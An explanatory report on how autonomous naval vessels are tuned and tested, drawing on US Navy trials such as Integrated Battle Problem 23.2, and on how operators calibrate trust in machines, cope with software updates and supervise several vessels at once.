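A detection threshold is among the simplest things to tune, and it shows why a change that looks like an improvement may not be one. In an example with invented numbers, a vessel's sensors pick up 100 small boats and 2,000 patches of wave or rain that could pass for boats during a week of rough seas. The software scores each one from 0 to 100 on how much it resembles a boat, and reports everything that scores above the threshold.

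| Threshold | Boats reported | Boats missed | False contacts reported | Share of reports that are boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95 | 5 | 400 | 19% |
| 70 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 46% |
| 85 | 65 | 35 | 20 | 76% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 removes 300 false contacts but also loses ten boats. The operator will notice at once that the vessel has stopped dodging waves, but she probably won't notice the missed boats, because the software doesn't report them. Tuning that relies on operators' complaints will therefore tend to push thresholds too high. To correct for this, the test team needs a separate record of which boats were there, for instance from trackers on the boats or a person watching the raw radar.

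Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a missed boat is as bad as *r* false contacts. Moving from 50 to 70 removes 300 false contacts but misses ten more boats, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is below 30. Moving on to 85 removes another 80 false contacts but misses another 20 boats, so it is worthwhile only if *r* is below 4. A crew that puts *r* at 10 should choose 70. Whoever is responsible for the vessel should set *r*, because it is a judgement about risk that an engineer cannot work out from the data.

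Adjusting the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires better information, such as data from a second kind of sensor, or a model that is better at distinguishing waves from boats.

### Changes during a trial and changes afterwards

The clearest public record of software changing during a trial involves small underwater drones that search the seabed with sonar, using software to pick out shapes that might be mines. In 2022, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired five firms to build tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying that software. According to ExecutiveBiz, the team collected new data at an exercise in autumn 2023, retrained the detection models and redeployed them. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed for an update fell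 from six months to a few days. The Navy can also radio a new model to a drone when it surfaces. gCaptain reports that the detection software has let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions that are two days shorter.

These before-and-after figures measure speed and labour, but they don't show whether the drones now miss fewer mines. A team that can retrain a model in four days instead of six months can correct or introduce mistakes 45 times faster.

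In the recorded trials of surface vessels, people mostly changed procedures during the trial and software afterwards. On the Pacific deployment described below, the unit's commander, Jeremiah Daley, tried different numbers of operators, different numbers of vessels per console and different ways of handing over control while the vessels were at sea, as Navy Times' *US Navy's four unmanned ships return from Pacific deployment* (2024) reports. Corrections to the navigation software went on a list for later, though engineers may also have made smaller adjustments along the way. Caution about such adjustments is sensible because changing a vessel in the middle of a trial produces results from two different systems, and pooling them gives an error rate that describes neither. Each update can also make an operator's experience of the old version misleading.

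### Digital Horizon

Task Force 59, the Fifth Fleet's unit for testing AI and uncrewed vessels, argued for having engineers and operators work side by side. Its three-week Digital Horizon event in Bahrain ended on 15 December 2022. The event brought together 17 firms and 15 systems, ten of which had never operated in the Middle East, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* (2022). The task force had already run uncrewed vessels in the region for more than 25,000 hours over the previous year.

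Ocean News' *Digital Horizon* describes about 30 tactical scenarios that imitated activity common in the region. Operators learned what worked and told the manufacturers, whose staff were on site. The task force's commander, Michael Brasseur, credited this arrangement with a pace of innovation the Navy had not seen before.

The most concrete change was to the interface. Before Digital Horizon, the task force had used separate software to recognise objects in images, to help command the drones, and to flag unusual behaviour at sea. During the event, it put all three on a single screen in its operations centre so that one operator could direct several systems. The task force also launched a drone from a US Coast Guard cutter for the first time, and worked on a network in which uncrewed systems relay images to one another when normal communications fail.

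This was probably quicker than exchanging reports by email with 17 companies. Integration problems, such as two systems formatting a position differently, become obvious as soon as someone connects the systems, and an engineer in the room can often fix them the same day. A single screen may also help an operator notice that a radar track and a camera image show the same boat. But the official account and Ocean News give no error rates for the software or the operators, so Digital Horizon is evidence that engineering got faster, and only weak evidence that decisions improved.

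### Integrated Battle Problem 23.2

Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, one of a series of US Pacific Fleet experiments with uncrewed systems, ran from 7 August 2023 to 15 January 2024. Four prototype vessels (Sea Hunter, Seahawk, Mariner and Ranger) sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles and visited Japan and Australia, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). Each spent up to 50 days at a time almost entirely under autonomous control, while staff supervised from California or from another ship.

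Nobody was aboard Sea Hunter or Seahawk except when entering or leaving port, Daley told DefenseScoop in *Navy's robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024). Ranger and Mariner carried people, and Potomac Officers Club reports that a master mariner monitored their software throughout the voyage because it was still in development.

DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing 'inappropriate' interactions at sea* reports the results that the programme manager, Captain Scot Searles, presented at a conference. The four vessels had over 183 encounters in which the collision rules applied. In more than 80% of them, the software behaved exactly as expected. About half of the rest were "questionable", meaning the vessel obeyed the rules but surprised the people watching. Searles compared this to a driverless car that brakes hard on a motorway for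 a reason nobody behind it can see. The remaining 14 encounters were "inappropriate".

Searles described several of the faults:

- A vessel had a blind spot where something blocked its antenna. The vessel master followed another ship into the blind spot, and thought the software reacted too slowly when it came out the other side.
- In rough seas, a vessel took up a heading on which its sensors produced more and more false contacts. It manoeuvred to avoid each of them.
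- Vessels sometimes had difficulty getting back to where they were meant to be, such as inside a box on the chart or at a fixed distance and bearing from another ship.
- In heavy rain, a wave or a cloud could look like a solid object, which again led to needless manoeuvres.

These faults need different repairs. The Navy was developing two optical systems to check radar contacts and AI to separate false contacts from real obstacles. It hoped to have prototypes on the vessels by the end of 2024. Because the optical systems add information, the vessels could in principle report fewer false contacts without missing more boats. Searles attributed the station-keeping trouble to a feedback loop that needed adjusting. He didn't specify a repair for the blind spot, but the options include moving the antenna or programming the software to treat a ship as still present after losing track of it.

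### What the figures can support

Fourteen out of 183 encounters is 7.7%. If the encounters were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 5% to 12%. The true uncertainty is larger, because encounters in the same storm or on the same vessel tend to go wrong together. Nobody has published a comparable figure for crewed ships, whose handling experienced mariners would also sometimes judge inappropriate by the same standard.

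People also intervened 157 times. Searles set aside 109 of these interventions as unrelated to autonomy and counted 48 as "of concern". Of the 48, 17 involved sensing and perception, nine involved manoeuvring decisions, eleven involved the hull, machinery or electrics, and the rest involved weather or other factors. He put the rate at one intervention of concern every 42 hours and said he was still not happy with a ship that needed a human every two days.

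The published intervention rates are inconsistent. Forty-eight interventions of concern, at one every 42 hours, imply about 2,000 hours of operation. At a briefing in April 2024, Searles gave a rate of one every 28 hours for all 157 interventions, as reported by Valenti (2024) in *SAS 2024*, which implies about 4,400 hours. The vessels covered 46,651 nautical miles, so 2,000 hours would mean an average speed of 23 knots, which looks too fast for months of ocean sailing. A total of 4,400 hours gives a more believable 11 knots, and would mean an intervention of concern only about every 92 hours. Perhaps the 42-hour figure covers only Ranger and Mariner, the two vessels with people aboard, but the briefings don't include enough detail to confirm this.

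How the Navy classified the interventions matters even more. In April, Searles said that interventions for autonomy came every four days, or every twelve in good weather. Valenti (2024), in *Stormy seas*, rightly replied that bad weather counts, since the Navy is unlikely to use these vessels only in calm water. The twelve-day figure helps an engineer judge whether the steering logic works when the sensors do, but a commander deciding how many people should watch the vessel in November needs the four-day figure.

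Searles set aside 109 interventions. Some were for convenience, as when a crew wanted to go faster than the speed the software had set. Others dealt with communications equipment, including encryption that lost synchronisation and had to be reloaded by somebody aboard. Such a fault matters for oversight, though not for collision avoidance, because an operator ashore cannot stop a vessel that cannot receive her command. On a ship with no crew, the fault might also last until somebody sails out to fix it.

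Searles also reported nearly 10,000 hours of autonomous operation over two years without a collision. This is reassuring, though it is a record of software and supervisors working together. Vessel masters disabled the prototypes 13 times during the exercise, and Searles said that fewer than half of those cases were actual concerns. Nobody knows what would have happened if the masters had waited. (Two uncrewed boats of other makes did collide in a Navy test off California in 2025.)

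### Did the vessels get better?

The most direct test of whether the repairs helped would be to send the same vessels back to sea and count interventions and poor encounters again. Two of them have sailed since the repairs. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports that Seahawk has deployed with an aircraft carrier's strike group, and that Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles on its own from Hawaii to San Diego. Seahawk can switch to another communications path if its main link fails, which at least addresses the kind of problem that accounted for many of the 109 interventions. However, these are the manufacturer's claims, and they include neither count.

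Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that in another recent trial a smaller boat, the T38 Devil Ray, ran for 192 hours off California with nobody aboard and no escort. That is longer than the four-day interval of 2023, but the boat and task were different, and the Devil Ray spent part of the time holding position. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports that government assessors tested two Romulus-25 boats at sea in December 2025 and judged that they had met the project's goals. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* (2026) describes a demonstration that lasted about three and a half hours, less than a tenth of the average gap between interventions of concern in 2023.

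The Navy now uses its trials to qualify companies for production contracts. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told the Senate that the technology was mature enough to replace government prototyping with a competitive marketplace. A company that completes demonstrations at sea becomes eligible for production contracts without further competition. The first round tested perception, navigation under the collision rules and a long mission, after which the Navy agreed to buy 30 medium-sized vessels from three firms at an average of $40 million each, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

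*Prototype Warfare* (Richards, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which tests whether a prototype meets a requirement, from experimentation, which explores whether experience with the prototype should change the requirement. Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 was mainly an experiment, and Searles could say openly that he had gone looking for the 14 bad encounters. A firm with a production contract at stake has a strong reason to fix faults beforehand but much less reason to publish them. The marketplace may well improve the vessels but leave the public with worse evidence about them.

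None of these trials provides error rates for the same vessel before and after a fix, so nobody outside the programmes can measure the gain from tuning. Even a second count could mislead, because the weather might be better and the operators would have had more practice. If engineers choose the vessel that did worst, it will probably do better next time whether or not they change anything, because part of a bad result is bad luck. If a second deployment had 183 encounters and seven inappropriate ones, half as many as before, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

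Testers could compare the old and new software more reliably by running both on the same recorded encounters, then alternating them at sea in similar conditions. Heistand and Payne's scores would suit this comparison well.

Tuning still very likely improves some decisions, as when an engineer finds that a vessel forgets ships behind its antenna and makes it remember them. The net effect is unknown, because a fix can create errors elsewhere, and the threshold example shows how easily those errors can go unnoticed.

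### When the sea changes

Tuning a system closely to one set of conditions can make it perform worse in others, a problem known in machine learning as overfitting. The threshold example came from a rough week in which 2,000 patches of wave or rain could be mistaken for boats. Suppose a calm week has the same 100 boats but only 200 such patches, and the software scores everything as before. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 now reduces false contacts only from 40 to ten, but still misses ten boats that the lower threshold would detect. For the crew that considered a missed boat ten times as bad as a false contact, the threshold of 70 that suited the rough week is therefore wrong for the calm one.

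Other conditions vary more than the waves do. Software that flags unusual behaviour must first be trained to recognise what is normal, and a pattern of fishing traffic that is normal in the Persian Gulf may be unusual in the Baltic. The mine-hunting software has the same difficulty, and Defense Daily describes its retraining as a way to keep up with changing conditions and enemy tactics. In Breaking Defense's *Not one-drone-fits-all* (2026), Rear Admiral Douglas Sasse warned more broadly that a capability that does well in Europe or the Middle East may not carry over to the Pacific, where distances are far greater.

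Exercises bring an extra risk because the organisers know what will happen. If engineers adjust a vessel until it handles 30 scenarios well, they have shown only that it can handle those 30. A fairer test would hold back some scenarios or use a place the engineers have not tuned it for. The Navy did something like this in April 2025, when it took control software to Portugal partly to test it in unfamiliar settings. Holloway (2025), in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, quotes the programme's manager as saying that the system reduces operators' workload and speeds up decisions, but reports no measurements of either.

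An enemy will also look for conditions outside the tuned range. For example, a vessel that reliably gives way to approaching boats is safe for other traffic in peacetime, but in a crisis an enemy could probably use a few fishing boats to control where it goes.

### From steering to shooting

Collision avoidance is unusually well suited to field tuning. Encounters with other ships are frequent, experienced mariners mostly agree on the right response, and testers can see the result within the hour. The other ship's crew is also normally trying to avoid a collision.

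Decisions to use force have few of these advantages. They are rare, and the people in the other boat may be trying to disguise what they are doing. It may take weeks to establish whether a boat above an undersea cable was sabotaging it or had a dead engine, and if the vessel has fired on the boat, perhaps nobody will ever find out. Even experts who have all the facts can disagree about the right decision, because proportionality requires a value judgement. A navy also could not reasonably tune a weapon by letting it make 14 inappropriate attacks and then correcting the software.

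The public results from Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 cover navigation and reliability, and the Navy declined to identify the payloads. Ranger fired an SM-6 missile in a 2021 test, which showed that the vessel can carry and launch the weapon, but not that it can choose a target. The trial in Portugal included automatic target recognition, and one of the researchers spoke of machines that reliably distinguish friend from foe, but Holloway's account gives no accuracy figures for that either.

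Steering and targeting can require opposite settings on the same detector. When a vessel is steering, the dangerous error is to miss a boat, so a cautious navy sets the threshold low and accepts false contacts. In the invented example, four in five boats reported at a threshold of 50 were really waves or rain, which caused many unnecessary turns. A gun needs a higher threshold because the dangerous error is a false match. A detector may have an excellent record of avoiding collisions because it treats almost anything as a boat, and a vessel that used the same setting to choose targets would endanger everyone nearby.

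## How do operators learn when to trust the machine and when to overrule it?

An operator who cannot check every contact has to decide which of the machine's outputs to accept. Trust calibration is the match between how far she relies on the system and how reliable it is in that situation. Poor calibration is costly in both directions, as Konaev and colleagues point out, because people either leave capable machines idle or depend on machines that cannot do the job. Four outcomes are possible:

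| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator relies on it | Correct reliance | Automation bias |
| The operator overrules it | Needless overruling (algorithm aversion) | Correct overruling |

A hypothetical vessel classifies small boats correctly 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. An operator who looks at the same images is correct 85% of the time in clear weather and 70% in fog. She does best if she accepts the vessel's answer in clear weather and uses her own in fog. If she had the same moderate trust in the vessel in both conditions, she would overrule it too often in clear weather and too seldom in fog.

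How much an operator should rely on the machine also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If firing at a harmless boat is 20 times as bad as letting a hostile one go, she should act on a "hostile" label only when the chance that it is right exceeds 20 in 21, or about 95%. If the labels are right 90% of the time, she should reject them, even though 90% of the labels she rejects will be correct. So an operator who overrules many correct outputs is not necessarily badly calibrated.

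*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when the software on the cable patrol misses a second boat and nobody looks for it. Errors of omission are harder to study because nothing prompts the operator to make a decision that a researcher could record.

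Overruling the machine needlessly can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The treaty drafts ask states to counter automation bias, but training that only teaches operators to doubt the machine could make such errors more likely.

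### Learning how a machine fails

An operator needs a mental model of a machine, an expectation of what it will do and where it will go wrong, to overrule it at the right moments. A more specific model is more useful. For example, someone who watched the Navy's prototypes cross the Pacific could have learned to expect needless swerves in heavy rain.

Konaev and colleagues divide trust in machines into dispositional, situational and learned trust. People bring dispositional trust with them, and it varies with age, personality and culture. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. In one survey they cite, 70% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans. Neither group's trust can be called well or badly calibrated, because the question wasn't about any particular machine.

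Learned trust requires feedback. The operator has to see what the machine reported, find out what was there, and notice what the mistakes have in common. Field trials help because testers usually know which boats were present. On patrol, an operator who dismisses an alert may never learn whether she was right.

Even with perfect feedback, reliability takes a long time to establish. A vessel that makes a mistake in one encounter out of ten has about a 4% chance of handling 30 encounters in a row without a fault. An operator needs to see about 300 faultless encounters to be similarly confident that the error rate is below one in a hundred. If all 300 took place in clear weather, she learns little from them about how the vessel performs in fog.

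### Watching instead of doing

Reliable automation makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People have other things to do, and checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom finds an error, so checking less is sensible as long as conditions don't change.

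Passive monitoring also reduces awareness. Someone steering a ship has to track the other traffic, but a supervisor can go an hour without doing so and then has to catch up when an alert arrives.

An operator's skill at intervening is likely to fade because she rarely uses it. At the Pacific deployment's reported rate of one intervention of concern every 42 hours, an operator on eight-hour watches would step in about once every five watches. If engineers made the vessels ten times as reliable, that would fall to about once every 52 watches, and the remaining cases would probably be harder than average. Better software therefore gives her less practice for the times it fails. A navy can replace that practice with simulator sessions or periods of steering by hand, but it has to set aside time for them.

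### Do soldiers rely on machines too much or too little?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds per picture and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after giving an initial answer, they received advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they called it extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

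People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these rates measure reliance, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

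In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, according to the paper's statistical model.

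The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made no significant difference. This looks like good calibration, because a test record is a better guide to reliability than whether the adviser is a machine.

It is less clear that West Point's training caused the difference in automation bias. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52%, which was barely better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

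Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably inflated. It counts every round in which the advice was right and the person did not switch to it. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals suggest that this filter was not applied. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 rounds before filtering, and the analysis has 516. If the filter was not applied, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

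*Black Box Warfare* (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*) provides stronger evidence of needless overruling. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real AI targeting system. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because officers should be more certain before approving strikes that would kill more civilians. It is aversion if the same officers would accept equally reliable advice from a human analyst.

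The Israeli participants were less averse to the system's recommendations, and evaluated them more thoughtfully, when the system explained them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the best designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. But they warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation improves calibration only if it raises acceptance of the machine's correct outputs more than acceptance of its mistakes.

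Researchers have also surveyed officers about what they would want from a system before working with it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems with randomly varied features, to estimate how much each feature matters. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment by Lushenko that varied nine attributes, including how the military would use the technology, for what outcomes, and with what oversight.

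This method can separate an officer's wish for accuracy from a wish for oversight, which a simple question about trust cannot do. However, it measures what officers say about imaginary systems. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow found that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

The aircraft tests and the surveys mostly measure how people approach a machine on their first day with it, so they provide little evidence of how an operator's judgement develops over months with the same vessel.

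### Does training a machine build trust in it?

Advocates of field tuning expect sailors to understand a vessel better if they have helped shape its behaviour. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, tested a similar idea on 40 infantry Marines. In a video game, each Marine drove a small ground robot along hallways, into rooms, around suspicious objects and across a courtyard.

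Nineteen of the Marines played a game in which they believed they were teaching the robot, and they saw a diagram of a neural network change on the screen after each repetition. The other 21 played the same game to learn what the robot could do, and were told that its autonomous mode was the best in Silicon Valley. A real robot then scouted a courtyard and a building while each Marine counted coloured blocks on another screen, a task that represented a squad leader's other duties.

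A hidden researcher was driving the robot, so it had not learned anything. For the Marines who thought they had trained it, he copied four of their choices from the game: how fast to cross the courtyard, whether to inspect a box, whether to peer into a room before entering, and how to search. For the others, he drove the same way every time. The study therefore tested how Marines were affected by believing they had trained a robot and then seeing it follow a few of their preferences.

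Twelve of the 19 "trainers" (63%) chose the autonomous mode over remote control, compared with nine of the other 21 (43%), but the difference was not statistically significant. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7, the trainers averaged 4.79 and the others 4.96. Both groups glanced at the robot's video feed about 37 times. The trainers spent significantly longer in the game, about 19 minutes compared with 15.

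Training a robot may still affect trust despite these results. Bad weather cut the planned sample from 50 to 40. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in choosing autonomous mode runs from roughly 10 percentage points lower among the trainers to 51 points higher, so the study could have missed a large effect. Marines who asked for remote control were also told that the controller was broken and had to use the autonomous mode anyway, which Yurkovich thinks may have reduced their trust. The trainers also didn't get to watch a replay of what the robot had supposedly learned before it went into the building.

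The study's measures treat more trust as better, a problem that a bigger sample would not fix. The study counts fewer glances at the robot as a sign of greater trust, but a Marine whose trust was well calibrated would look more often when the robot was doing something it was bad at. To measure calibration, researchers would have to make the robot fail in some situations and test whether the people who had trained it were better at predicting those failures.

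Yurkovich also describes an experiment by Gutzwiller and Reeder in which people trained software to plan searches. Participants chose plans from the human-trained software more often than plans from software that had learned without human help, yet they trusted the human-trained plans less. Yurkovich points out that participants were rating plans from software somebody else had trained. Neither study therefore shows whether people place their trust better when they tune a machine themselves. The extra minutes in the game suggest that tuning it may get them to spend more time with it.

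### When a better machine makes a worse team

Even if tuning builds familiarity, the next update can undo it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still hurt the team's performance when the new version makes mistakes where the user had learned to rely on the old one.

In an invented case, a patrol vessel classifies 100 contacts, 60 in clear weather and 40 in rain. The old version gets all 60 right in clear weather but only 20 of the 40 in rain. Its operator has learned this, so she accepts its answer in clear weather and judges the contacts in rain herself, getting 36 of the 40 right. Engineers can then choose between two updates:

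| | Old version | More accurate update | More compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right in clear weather | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Machine right in rain | 20 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Machine's overall accuracy | 80% | 92% | 90% |
| Team's accuracy if the operator keeps her habits | 96% | 90% | 96% |

The more accurate update cuts the machine's errors from 20 to eight but raises the team's from four to ten. The operator accepts six mistakes in clear weather that she had no reason to expect, and she gains nothing from the improvement in rain because she ignores the machine there.

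She could do better by reversing her habits, judging the clear-weather contacts herself and accepting the machine's answers in rain. If she gets 59 of the 60 clear-weather contacts right, the team reaches 97%. That is slightly better than before, but she has to judge 60 contacts instead of 40, and she first has to notice that the machine has changed.

She could take a long time to notice the new mistakes, because they occur on contacts she has stopped checking. Even if she spot-checks one clear-weather contact in ten, and the machine gets one in ten wrong, she will find a mistake only about once every 100 contacts. She would need about 300 contacts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take roughly 75 days at four contacts a day. The Navy can now retrain its mine-hunting software in a few days, so engineers could replace the software many times before a user discovered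 where one version fails.

Bansal and colleagues found in three high-stakes domains that standard machine-learning methods do not produce compatible updates. They proposed a training objective that adds a penalty for new errors, which are errors on cases the old version got right. Developers can set the size of the penalty, and a larger one generally makes the update more compatible but somewhat less accurate.

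*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by fitting the update to each user, because people differ in the situations where they learn to rely on a system. In one set of results, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7%, though the standard deviation was 17 points. The "users" in that test were household categories such as husband, wife and own child, so the result shows that the method can work on data but provides little evidence of how real operators would respond.

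The case for keeping updates compatible with what operators have learned is strongest when they know the system well, updates are frequent, and mistakes are hard to notice. A new crew has no habits to protect and may as well get the most accurate version. An update that fixes a dangerous fault should go out even if it disrupts what an experienced crew has learned.

Frequent tuning can therefore undermine the familiarity it is supposed to build. An operator who spends three weeks beside the engineers may come to know very well a version that has since been replaced. Regression tests can help if testers compare the two versions case by case. The 92% version would pass a test of total accuracy alone, but this comparison would reveal the six new mistakes in clear weather, and somebody could tell the operator about them before she sails.

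### The Patriot cases of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which checks by radio whether an aircraft is friendly. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, in an organisation that routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

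In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Tornado did not answer the IFF interrogation. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. Limited communications also kept them from having the fullest available picture of the airspace.

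This was an error of commission, but blaming a few careless operators would be unfair, because the crew trusted the system as much as the Army had taught them to. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that senior people are at fault if they write procedures telling others to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

Weaknesses in the interface and the training made each other worse. A symbol for an incoming missile gives the crew a conclusion, but not the chance that the object is a friendly aircraft that met the same criteria. That chance depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying in the area. In a hypothetical campaign with 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles, software that recognises every missile and mislabels only one flight in a thousand would produce 20 missile warnings, ten of them false. A crew that knew only that the software classified aircraft correctly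 99.9% of the time would trust its warnings far too much. Better training could have taught the crew to expect false alarms, and a better display could have helped them recognise one, but they would still have needed time to check the display.

The Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification and the Patriot crew accepted a wrong one, so a general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, could not have prevented both errors.

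### What carries over to the next machine

A week of training at Fort Benning, Georgia, gives some idea of what operators must relearn for each system. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports that in October 2018, a crew of soldiers and a crew of Marines became the first military crews to operate the Army's Robotic Wingman, an armed uncrewed vehicle controlled from a second vehicle. Each crew had four service members and a driver from the engineering team.

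The crews studied the Army's standard direct-fire sequence in the classroom: detect a target, identify it, decide whether to engage, engage, and assess the result. They learned the vehicle's controls and displays in a simulator, along with how to work together at their stations, and then practised with the real vehicle on a firing range. The firing sequence applies to many weapons, and the soldiers and Marines already had experience of scouting or machine-gun operations, so they mostly had to learn how this machine behaved and what its screens showed.

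Operators of uncrewed vessels can carry over their knowledge of the collision rules and the laws of war from one system to the next, along with the discipline of reporting clearly to a commander. They can also keep habits such as asking how thoroughly a system has been tested and remembering that most warnings of a rare threat may be false. The West Point results suggest that people can apply some of this general judgement to an adviser they have never used. But Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on the machine more than people with none, which is a reason to be careful with short courses on AI.

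Each model has its own controls, displays and response times, which an operator can probably learn in days, partly in a simulator. Learning how the machine fails takes longer, because failures are rare and the operator has to see enough of them, in enough kinds of weather and traffic, to recognise the conditions that cause them. Recorded failures from other vessels can help operators learn this faster, provided those vessels run the same software. Schaefer and colleagues warn that people may misuse a system or stop using it when it does not behave as they expect, even if it is working properly.

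A software update can make an operator's knowledge of how a system fails out of date. A rule requiring operators to have a set number of hours with a model would therefore be inadequate unless it also covered software versions. An operator who moves between three vessels with the same hulls and screens but different versions of the software needs a different set of expectations for each.

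## How many machines can one person oversee?

An operator who watches several vessels at once has to divide her time between them and remember how each one fails. How many she has time for depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back to that level.

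### Fan-out

The standard formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A machine runs alone for its neglect time, takes up a person for its interaction time, and then runs alone again. The share of her attention that it demands is therefore

interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle, is the number of such shares that fit into her whole attention:

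fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can oversee, is the time a robot can run without help divided by the time the operator spends helping it, plus one for the robot she is helping. If a robot can run for an hour without help and then needs five minutes of her attention, the fan-out is 60/5 + 1, or 13. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* showed how to measure these quantities in experiments, and *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applied the same idea to teams of several robots.

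A high fan-out isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Neglect time also depends on trust, since an operator who distrusts a robot steps in sooner. By the same logic, an operator with automation bias will leave her machines alone for longer than she should, and if researchers measure neglect time by when she steps in, her fan-out will look high.

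The formula also assumes that each machine gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In one experiment that measured both kinds of delay, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Waiting for a busy operator averaged 35 seconds, while waiting for the operator to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

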